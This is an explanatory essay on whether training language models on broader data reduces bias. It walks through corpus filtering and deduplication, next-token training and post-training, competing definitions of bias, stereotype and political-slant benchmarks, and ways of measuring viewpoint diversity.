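# Does Broader Training Data Make AI Less Biased?

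## The claim, and how text becomes a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, which influences its later answers about people and politics. Many people who worry about bias in those answers therefore focus on the writing used for training. They claim that a model trained on a wide range of long-form human discourse will be less biased than one trained on a narrow or heavily selected collection.

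Bias has several technical meanings, and a model can be biased in one sense but not in another. Most people who claim that broader data reduces bias use the word loosely, to mean a tilt for or against a group of people or towards one side of a dispute. They also tend to overlook how training works. Engineers discard most of the text they collect and reweight the rest, and they later train the model further on a quite different kind of text. People who make the claim tend to assume instead that the model learns from the collected text more or less as it was written.

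A language model learns from a collection of text called its corpus, which it processes as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in the corpus, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that people can talk to, using example answers and judgements about which answers are better.

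### From a web page to a corpus

Suppose someone published a 900-word post on a British motorists' forum in 2019, arguing that a city should not charge drivers to enter its centre. The post would most likely reach a language model through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers build many of their corpora. About once a month, the foundation behind the archive runs a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Common Crawl counts 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in that month's crawl, and only 479 million of those pages had addresses that no previous crawl had visited. The archive therefore holds many pages several times over, and the motorist's post may well be one of them.

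Many developers don't disclose the next steps. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States, publishes them along with the data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for most of the process behind the model family of that name. The process began with 104 crawls, the last from December 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Software first removed the formatting code from each page. The documents then went through a series of filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove documents before training. One blocked the addresses of spam and adult sites. Others dropped pages that were very short or very long, or that consisted largely of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language detector then kept only pages with English text. The motorist's post would probably pass all these filters, but the language detector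 would remove the same argument written in Polish on a Warsaw forum. About 15% of the documents, 38.8 billion, remained.

The team then removed copies. They computed a short fingerprint from each document's text, so that identical texts had identical fingerprints, and kept one document per fingerprint. This removed two thirds of the pool. A second pass looked for near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version. A third pass cut long passages that recurred across the pool, mostly boilerplate. These steps left 9.7 billion documents. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another pipeline for English pages only, in which removing exact copies cut a similar share, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

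Two classifiers, small programs that have learned from examples how to sort text, then labelled the remaining pages. One assigned each page to one of 24 topics, including "Politics". The other scored each page's quality. Its examples of good text were collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, along with answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. For poor text, it used a sample of general web pages. The motorist's post therefore scores well to the extent that it resembles a helpful reply to a question. The team divided the pages in each topic into twenty tiers by score. Nothing in the procedure sorts pages by the position they take, so a post in favour of the charge would fall under the same topic as the post against it.

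The last step was mixing, which sets how much of each kind of text goes into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different blends, tested each on a set of tasks, and used the results to estimate which blend would give the best average score. For web text, that blend had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web itself. The team also left out low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. In their example, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. How this kind of selection affects the range of opinion in a corpus is a large, separate question, but the motorist's post could be left out or repeated seven times.

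The finished corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of them and academic PDFs another 13.6%. Most of the rest is code and mathematics, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%. Of the original 252.6 billion documents, 3.15 billion, or about one in eighty, contributed any text. That ratio exaggerates the loss of distinct writing, because so much of the archive is duplicate pages. All languages except English were removed. By contrast, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the announcement of a competing model family, reports pretraining on 200 languages, more than 100 of them with over a billion tokens each.

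### Predicting the next token

Suppose the corpus contains one hundred passages in which the question "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?" comes just before a one-word answer. Sixty of the passages come from a town-planning journal, where the answer is "yes" 54 times and "no" 6 times. The other forty come from the motorists' forum, where it is "yes" 8 times and "no" 32 times. In total, the answer is "yes" 62 times and "no" 38 times.

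During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A confident wrong guess is very expensive. After each batch of text the procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, so as to lower the penalty. If the model had nothing to go on but the question, and gave "yes" the probability q and "no" the probability 1 − q, its average penalty over the hundred passages would be

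L(q) = −0.62 ln q − 0.38 ln(1 − q).

This penalty is smallest when 0.62/q equals 0.38/(1 − q), which happens at q = 0.62, where the penalty is about 0.66. A model that put 99% on the majority answer would have a penalty of about 1.76. Pretraining thus pushes the model towards the frequencies in the corpus, and the penalty has no term for whether an answer is right or fair.

But the model does have more to go on than the question. It also reads whatever stands before it, and the penalty falls further if its prediction varies with that context. After a page of planning-journal prose the best probability for "yes" is 90%; after a page of forum talk it is 20%. A base model that has learned this can voice either answer, in the manner of the people who gave it, and the text that a user types first does much to decide which one appears. (A real model does not keep a tally of passages. It generalises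 from millions of loosely similar ones, so its probabilities only approximate such counts.)

Breadth is the number of different sources, groups, languages and positions in a corpus, as distinct from its size. Doubling every passage would double the corpus but leave the share of "yes" at 62%. Adding passages from a third source, say shopkeepers in the city centre, could change that share and would give the model another context to distinguish. Removing copies can change it too. If twenty of the 38 "no" passages were copies of one campaign leaflet, and the pipeline kept just one, there would be 62 "yes" to 19 "no", and the share of "yes" would rise to 77% without anyone intending a political change. Whether 62% or 77% is the fairer figure depends on whether a corpus ought to count texts or the people behind them, which cannot be decided from the training procedure.

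### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, so when asked about the congestion charge, it may reply or it may produce five more questions in the style of a survey. Post-training makes it answer, and Olmo 3's post-training had three steps. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction, now on examples of requests with good replies. Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

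These steps can override the frequencies in the corpus. If the preferred replies always set out the case for and against the charge, the assistant will tend to do the same, although hardly any single passage in the corpus did. If the preferred replies all favour the charge, the views of the 38% who objected may be missing from its answers, even though they are still in the corpus. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University, points out that paid annotators supply many of the rankings, while the managers and clients above them often choose which values should count. It adds that developers' own values enter the corpus through the way they define quality.

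The two phases are less distinct than their names suggest. Olmo 3's base training included a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens. The team classes more than half of these as synthetic, mostly text that other models had written or rewritten, and some of that text was instructions with replies. So even a base model may differ from a plain record of what people wrote, and a test of an assistant's answers measures the combined effect of the corpus and everything that came after it.

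### Who makes the claim

The fullest statement of the claim comes from an unsigned blog post, *Gen AI Without Bias?*. It starts from "Read and grow", a slogan of the library movement in the Indian state of Kerala, and observes that nobody added that people should read only approved books. The post argues that readers learn to judge between prejudiced and enlightened writing by meeting both, and that a model should likewise learn from "the messy totality of recorded human expression", including the Upanishads and *Mein Kampf*. Post-training would then control the model's behaviour. The post cites no experiment and relies heavily on the analogy between a reader and a model. But a child who reads widely has teachers and experience to judge books against, while next-token prediction rewards a good imitation of a prejudiced book as much as a good imitation of an enlightened one.

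Companies and institutions that hold large stores of human writing make narrower claims. Steve Huffman, the chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, said in a 2026 interview that models depend on its conversations because they are natural and because Reddit "covers basically every topic imaginable". Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data* also reports that Reddit licenses its data to Google and OpenAI and is suing Anthropic over unauthorised use, so Huffman was describing something his company sells. His remark is also only about topics, and a forum can discuss every topic from a limited set of positions. Models don't always train on Reddit's text as conversation, either. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used another model to rewrite posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions, which made up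 5.9% of the shorter second stage of training.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, comes closer to the claim. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* quotes its warning that when developers leave Wikipedia out, answers become "less accurate, less diverse, and less verifiable". Academic researchers usually mean something else by breadth. In UBC's *ChatGPT has read almost the whole internet* (2024), the computer scientists Vered Shwartz and Mehar Bhatia call for datasets from different cultures, arguing that the sheer quantity of web text had not provided them.

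The most prominent statement from a developer has been Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025. In it, Meta says that all leading models have historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blames "the types of training data available on the internet". This supports the part of the claim that traces a model's tilt to its text. It fits less well with the idea that broader text reduces the tilt, because the internet is the broadest source of text that any developer has. Meta goes on to report improvements, including a fall in refusals on such topics from 7% to below 2%, but doesn't mention a change to the training data, and developers usually shape refusals in post-training. Outsiders have little information with which to check Meta's explanation. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for naming the largest public datasets it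 used. Experts cited in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) doubted that neutrality was the main aim, and saw an attempt to please the political right.

Others agree that the text is to blame but conclude that careful selection reduces bias better than breadth does. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the chatbot Grok, is the best-known example. Ngo's *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (2025) reports that on 20 June 2025 Musk complained of "far too much garbage" in any model trained on uncorrected data, and proposed to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result. He planned to add missing information as well as delete errors, and invited users to send in "divisive facts", which Business Today (2025) explains as statements that are politically incorrect but, in Musk's view, true. Free Press Journal's *Elon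 Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports a later plan to add a much narrower source to Grok's training, SpaceX's internal data, including its employees' contributions.

Pasha Kamyshev, a former technology worker, argues for selection by people instead. In *Trump and Elon want TRUTH online*, an opinion piece in The Blaze, Kamyshev rejects the popular idea that a neutral model lies underneath post-training. The worked example above supports this, since what lies underneath is a set of frequencies. Kamyshev attributes much of the slant to Reddit, citing a list of the web domains that models cite most, where Reddit comes first at 40%. But the sites that models cite in their answers don't show the make-up of a pretraining corpus. Kamyshev proposes a "human-generated and curated set of true facts", maintained by an organisation that the government would endorse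 but not run.

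## What it means to call a model biased

Meta wanted a model that leaned less to the left, Kamyshev wants answers that agree with a set of true facts, and Shwartz and Bhatia want data from more of the world's cultures. All of them could call their aim "less bias", but a model can improve by one of these standards and get worse by another. So nobody can test whether broader training data reduces bias without first saying which kind of bias they mean.

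### One example, five meanings

Suppose 88% of the nurses in a country are women, and three models each write thousands of sentences about an unnamed nurse. One model writes "she" 88% of the time, which matches the country. Another writes it 50% of the time, which treats the sexes equally, and the third writes it 97% of the time, which exaggerates a real difference. Someone who wants accuracy would call the 50% model biased, while someone who wants equal treatment would call the 88% model biased. As long as most nurses are women, no model can satisfy both.

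A corpus can also be called biased if its contents differ from the population it should represent. If 97% of the nurses in the corpus are women, the 97% model has learned its text accurately, and the misrepresentation is in the text. Somebody has to choose that population, though. The share of women among nurses varies between countries, and a corpus with the right share might still come from a very narrow set of writers.

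A model has a stereotyped association when it connects one group with a trait or role more readily than it connects a comparable group. The 88% model associates women with nursing in this way, even though the association matches the real world.

Political slant is a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards one side of political disputes, relative to a stated reference point. The pronouns are weak evidence of it. If a user asked whether the government should pay to recruit more men into nursing, any of the three models might argue for or against.

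A model departs from the truth when its answer is false. If the user asked what share of nurses are women, "about half" would be wrong, even though it sounds even-handed. The recruitment question has no correct answer in that sense, because people who agree on every fact about nurses could still disagree about what the government should pay for.

Lastly, bias can mean the slant users perceive, which depends on the reader as well as the text. A model that writes "he or she" for every nurse may seem polite to one reader and political to another.

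### Pairs of sentences

Researchers usually test for stereotyped associations with pairs of sentences. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers in the United States write pairs that differ only in the words identifying a group. In one pair, the first sentence calls people who live in trailer parks alcoholics, and the second says the same of people who live in mansions. The 1,508 pairs cover nine categories, including race, religion, age and disability. The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, so a model with no preference scores 50%.

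To measure preference, Nangia and colleagues took the words that the two sentences share and hid them one at a time. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each hidden word, and added up the logarithms:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | the rest of S),

where the uᵢ are the shared words. The model prefers whichever sentence has the higher total. The sum leaves out the words that differ because some are simply more common. "John" may appear in a corpus more often than "Shaniqua", and a model could favour a sentence about John for that reason alone. Three widely used models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%.

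Researchers still use a revised version of the test, alongside a similar one called StereoSet. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes pairs that keep the group and change the trait, such as a sentence about Italy being full of "lazy" people and the same sentence with "diligent". *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that StereoSet also has a third option, a sentence unrelated to the context. This option lets researchers check that a model can tell sense from nonsense.

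The ideal score of 50% reflects a standard of equal treatment. A simple version of the test might have a hundred pairs like "The nurse said she was tired" and "The nurse said he was tired". A model that always gives "she" a probability of 88% rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely in every pair, so its stereotype score is 100%. The 97% model also scores 100%, because the score measures how often a model favors the stereotype, not how strongly. Only the 50% model gets the ideal score, even though it underestimates the share of women in nursing. For most pairs in CrowS-Pairs, no statistic could make the stereotype accurate, as with a sentence that calls trailer-park residents alcoholics. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for such sentences, but for occupations it can conflict with accuracy.

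The test has other weaknesses. When crowdworkers checked samples from both datasets, they accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and only 62% of those from StereoSet. The stereotypes are American. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also notes that short, isolated sentences can't capture bias that builds up over a longer text. Scores for single categories are noisy too. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by about 4 percentage points, but their scores for physical appearance varied by 19. A small improvement in one category is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less biased.

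### Policy questions in many wordings

Many researchers have measured political slant by giving models the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as 62 statements with a fixed choice of answers, which place the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. The results depend on how the test is given. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models answered differently when they weren't forced to pick an option, and that their answers also changed when the researchers paraphrased the statements. The test also differs from ordinary use, since users rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires.

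In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) replaced the questionnaire with writing tasks. They took 3,916 templates, such as a request for a blog post or a poem, from real conversations with chatbots and kept the users' misspellings. They combined every template with 212 issues, each framed neutrally ("capitalism"), positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively ("capitalism being bad"), which made about 2.49 million prompts. Another model then labelled each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

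Röttger and colleagues say a model has an issue bias if it nearly always writes in favour of an issue under the neutral framing. They distinguish this from political bias, which can only be identified by comparing the model's stances with those of parties or voters. A model that always favours recruiting more men into nursing has an issue bias, but whether this makes it left-wing depends on which parties support the policy.

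In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure bias without defining a political midpoint. They gave models the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and compared the tone and helpfulness of the replies. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make what it called a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. By this standard, a model can hold a strong opinion without being biased if it treats both sides alike. Someone still has to decide which subjects are counterparts. The paper pairs Obama with Reagan, for example, and a critic could reasonably ask why it didn't pair him with Trump.

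### Ratings by readers

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College left the judgement of bias to readers. They collected answers from 24 models to questions on 30 political topics. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Americans then compared pairs of anonymised answers. The 10,007 raters made 180,126 evaluations.

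Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. This agreement is the best evidence in the study because it is hard to attribute to one party's suspicion of technology companies. Raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they could not reliably tell from neutral.

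One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. An Alibaba model argued for abolition on grounds of fairness and the value of life, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw the answer as left-leaning, which they could do even if everything in it was true. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, raters saw less bias and trusted the answers more. But Hall warns that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that neutral answers can favour the status quo. Raters might prefer an evasive answer even when a question has a true one.

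### An American test and a Swedish one

Two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, published in June, the Washington Post asked six models American political questions that AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* traces to the Stanford and Dartmouth research. The models had to answer in 30 words, with personalisation turned off, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that every model gave more answers with only left-leaning positions than with only right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3%. GPT-5.5's single right-leaning answer made up 3% of its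 total, so the test had only about thirty questions.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the IssueBench method to the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from popular quizzes that match voters to parties, and added ten of their own. They combined these 107 issues with 77 writing tasks and three framings to produce 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in total, all in Swedish. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the responses, and the researchers converted the labels to numbers from +2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against).

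They then averaged each model's responses to the neutral framing. On a proposal to introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. It refused three times, and refusals don't count. Its position was therefore

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 ≈ −0.46.

The quizzes also gave the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, scored as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions on the 97 quiz issues. All six models were numerically closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), which announced the study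 in October, names Grok as the exception because it differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

The table covers the five model families that appear in both tests. The Moderates are the largest party in Sweden's centre-right governing coalition.

| Model family | US: left only | US: right only | US: both | Distance from Social Democrats | Distance from Moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
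| GPT | 80% | 3% | 17% | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% | 1.49 | 1.58 |

The choice of models can't explain the whole contrast, because both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, though they used different versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Bruinsma and colleagues point to the political context, since Sweden is generally further to the left than the United States. GPT-5.5 argued for a single-payer healthcare system, which is a left-leaning position in American politics. In Sweden, where taxes already pay for most health care, supporting such a system would hardly distinguish one party from another.

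Röttger and colleagues' earlier results support this explanation. They used the same kind of writing tasks as the Swedish study but compared the models with American voters on 20 issues. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans, so writing tasks don't automatically make models look centrist. The models didn't always agree with Democrats, though. They consistently opposed the death penalty, on which Democrats divided almost evenly. The models in that study date from 2024, however, so the comparison can't establish that the country caused the difference.

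The Swedish study's design could also have been enough to place the models between left-wing and right-wing parties. Its "neutral" prompts often presupposed the proposal, such as by asking for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A cooperative model will tend to argue in favour, and no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Excluding Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which point in opposite political directions. A model that argues for whatever the user proposes will agree with left-wing parties on some issues and right-wing parties on others, and end up between them.

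Another problem with the distances is that no party has a position of zero, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be at least 1 away from every party on every issue. The party closest to it would be the one with the mildest positions, whatever their direction. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals.

Differences in length and scoring may have widened the contrast between the American and Swedish results. The thirty-word American answers had little room for a second point of view, while the Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens. One reporter scored the American answers, and a model scored the Swedish texts. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking the model's labels against human judgements.

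A Danish study helps explain the contrast a little, because it used a quiz in a party system similar to Sweden's. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several models a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 election. The models' answers were centrist or left of centre and tended to favour certain parties. The Nordic reference point probably accounts for part of the contrast, but the Swedish finding of no preference may depend a good deal on its prompts and distance measures. Asking the same models the Post's questions in Swedish, and scoring the answers against Swedish parties, would separate these explanations better.

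Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, used the average American as their reference point and found ChatGPT's values misaligned with it. People do not always want balance between left and right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Gemini, the most balanced model by the Post's measure, was the only one to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory.

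### Which meanings a new corpus could affect

Changing the corpus most directly affects how well the corpus represents a population, because post-training and instructions don't change it. It could also change stereotyped associations. Yahia and colleagues found that these associations form early in pretraining and reflect which words occur together in the corpus.

Political slant could change as well, but post-training alone can shift it. Phan and colleagues trained a small model further on about a thousand prompts, and its score for even-handed tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. A fall in slant between two versions of a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its corpus improved. The measured slant of an unchanged model can also shift if the researcher compares it with Swedish parties instead of American voters.

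More training text could fill gaps in a model's factual knowledge or outweigh errors it has learned, but only if the text is accurate. On value questions such as the death penalty, more text could change which arguments the model gives, but it couldn't make the model's answer true.

Broader training data would change perceived slant only as far as it changed the answers people read. Hall and colleagues reduced perceived slant with a single instruction, without any training, and it could rise again if readers' politics changed.

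Even when a broader corpus changes a model, the change can be an improvement by one standard and not by another. Suppose a broader corpus moved the 97% model to 88%. The model would now be accurate about nurses, but its stereotype score on the hundred nurse sentences would still be 100%. If developers added texts about male nurses until the model wrote "she" half the time, the score would reach its ideal of 50%, but the model would understate the share of nurses who are women.

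## What counts as a wide range of viewpoints

"Broader" needs a definition as much as "biased" does. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn what people think about charging drivers to enter a city centre. The developer can add to the training corpus either the archive of a motorists' forum or written replies to a public consultation in a city with three official languages.

| Unit | Forum archive | Consultation replies |
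|---|---|---|
| Documents | 20,000 | 40 |
| Tokens | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Authors | 5,000 | 40 |
| Groups | 1 (drivers) | 6 (drivers, shopkeepers, bus users and others) |
| Languages | 1 | 3 |
| Positions | 2 | 5 |
| Distinct arguments | 9 | 31 |

The forum archive has more documents, tokens and authors, but the consultation is broader by every other count. People can support the same position with different arguments. One person may reject the charge because it would hurt shops, and another because the cameras would record everyone's movements. A viewpoint is a position together with the reasons its holders give, so the last two rows come closest to measuring a range of viewpoints. The numbers of authors, groups and languages are only indirect evidence of how many viewpoints a collection contains.

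People who build datasets often don't say which unit they mean. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 text and image datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. The creators used "diverse" to describe variety in anything from weather to verbs to ethnicity, and they explicitly said why they needed diverse data for only 52.9% of the datasets. One collection of Twitter posts covered six English-speaking countries, all Western, and left out others such as Botswana and Singapore. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that researchers still don't always make clear which definition of diversity they use.

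### Size, topic and opinion

A very large collection can be narrow. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* ran a poll using a list of 10 million people and failed to predict the presidential election. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, explains that most of the names came from telephone directories and car registrations, so the list left out many voters who had neither a telephone nor a car. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) recounts that the pollster George Gallup blamed the magazine for caring about the size of its sample rather than who was in it.

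A collection can also become broader without growing. For *emb-diversity* (2026), researchers sampled 1,000 lines of news from the Common Pile, an open text collection, then mixed in other kinds of text, such as scientific abstracts and material from YouTube, while keeping the total size the same. Two standard diversity scores rose with every kind of text they added.

These scores rely on an embedding model, which turns each text into a point in space so that texts with similar content lie close together. The further apart the points are, the higher the diversity. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to choose web pages for pretraining, favouring pages with kinds of content that were scarce in the collection. The Vendi score of a collection is roughly the number of completely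 different documents that would be equally diverse. It was about 204 for the chosen pages, against 168 for a random selection of the same size.

Distance between texts mostly reflects their subject and style. Posts for and against a congestion charge share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would probably lie close together, and a soup recipe would lie far from both. Adding a thousand recipes could therefore raise a diversity score based on distance more than adding every post from one side of the dispute. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) treats vocabulary, meaning, syntax, topic and genre as separate dimensions, and advises researchers to measure the ones that matter for their task. Those five don't include opinion, which matters most for political slant.

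One existing method comes closer to it. *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (2026) describes how Stasaski and Hearst used a model that classifies whether one text contradicts another or follows from it. They treated contradiction as a sign of diversity and a text that follows from another as redundant. This method would distinguish "the charge will cut traffic" from "the charge won't cut traffic". It could still miss the difference between the objections about shops and cameras, since both can be true.

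Zhao and colleagues want dataset builders to measure diversity the way social scientists measure other abstract qualities. Builders would define the kind of diversity they want and choose an observable indicator of it. They would then check that repeating the collection gives a similar result, and that the indicator measures the intended kind of diversity. For example, an embedding score is a poor measure of diversity of opinion if adding recipes to the dataset raises it. For 48.5% of the datasets, the builders relied on how well a model performed after training, which can improve for reasons unrelated to diversity.

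### Variety, evenness and disparity

A developer who chooses viewpoints as the unit still needs to know more than how many there are. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) divides diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of categories, evenness (which Stirling calls balance) is how equally the items are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but less disparity. An electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources has high disparity and low evenness.

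The effective number of viewpoints combines variety with evenness:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²),

where each p is the share of texts that express one viewpoint. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two texts drawn at random express the same viewpoint. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, this chance is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815, and the effective number is about 1.2. With equal thirds it is 3. Ecologists increasingly favour measures of this family, called Hill numbers, because they are easy to interpret, as Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, explain. An effective number of 1.2 means that the corpus is only a little more diverse than one with a single viewpoint.

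The effective number changes little when a rare viewpoint is added. It is 1.22 for shares of 90% and 10%, and 1.23 for shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, so a developer who looked only at this figure could easily miss the third viewpoint. Evenness is also easy to overlook. Estève and colleagues examined 269 papers on language technology with "diverse" or "diversity" in their titles. Only 188 measured diversity, most often by counting categories or averaging distances, and almost none measured evenness by itself.

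Disparity matters because people can divide one position into many. Suppose a third of the texts want a charge of £10, a third want £11 and a third want no charge. The effective number is 3, although most readers would see little more than two viewpoints. Treating the first two as one gives shares of two thirds and one third, and an effective number of 1.8. Stirling's formula avoids the all-or-nothing choice between merging and separating them:

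D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ.

The sum runs over every pair of different viewpoints, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 for identical viewpoints to 1 for completely different ones. If the distance between £10 and £11 is 0.1 and the other distances are 1, D is about 0.23, and the effective number, 1/(1 − 2D), is about 1.9. When every distance is 1, this gives the same result as the simpler formula.

Without some correction of this kind, anyone could make a corpus look broader by listing finer versions of the same position. The problem affects answers too. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that if a system gives every listed perspective equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

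However, someone has to set the distances between viewpoints. A transport economist might see a flat charge and a charge based on emissions as very different policies, while a driver who can afford neither might see no difference. Stirling accepts that such judgements depend on perspective, and doubts that there is one correct way to combine the three properties into an index. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, measures each property separately on a scale from 0 to 1 before recombining them. The separate scores at least show whether a corpus scores poorly because viewpoints are missing, one dominates, or they are all much alike.

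### What a representative corpus would represent

Developers could avoid some of these choices by making the corpus "representative", but that word has several meanings too. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller studied its use in a series of articles that began in 1979. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list six uses from their early surveys:

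- praise for the data, with no justification
- the absence of any force that selects some cases over others
- a miniature of the population, with every group in proportion
- a typical or ideal case
- coverage of every part of the population, in whatever proportions
- a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer describes later

The full series has nine definitions, according to *Statistics and language*.

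Miniature and coverage conflict most directly. Suppose one resident in 500 holds a certain view of the congestion charge. A miniature made of 100 texts would leave that view out, and a random draw of 100 residents would miss it about 82% of the time. A collection of 100 texts built for coverage would include it, but even a single text would give the view five times its share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers introducing datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Coverage appeared in 66 of them and the miniature in 15, while ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

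The better choice depends on what the corpus is for. Someone who wants to predict a referendum needs a corpus that represents views in proportion to how many voters hold them, while someone who wants to know every serious argument before voting needs one that includes even the arguments few people make. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) find a similar pattern in debates about diversity in science, where different concepts of diversity tend to come with different ethical and knowledge-related reasons for valuing it.

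A representative corpus also has to represent particular people in particular respects, because no corpus can match a population in every respect at once. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with "The Congress", a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity. One delegate could stand for cattlemen, Uruguayans or men with red beards, and only the whole world would be a perfect congress. Similarly, a post on a British motorists' forum could stand for drivers, Britons, opponents of the charge or people who like to argue online.

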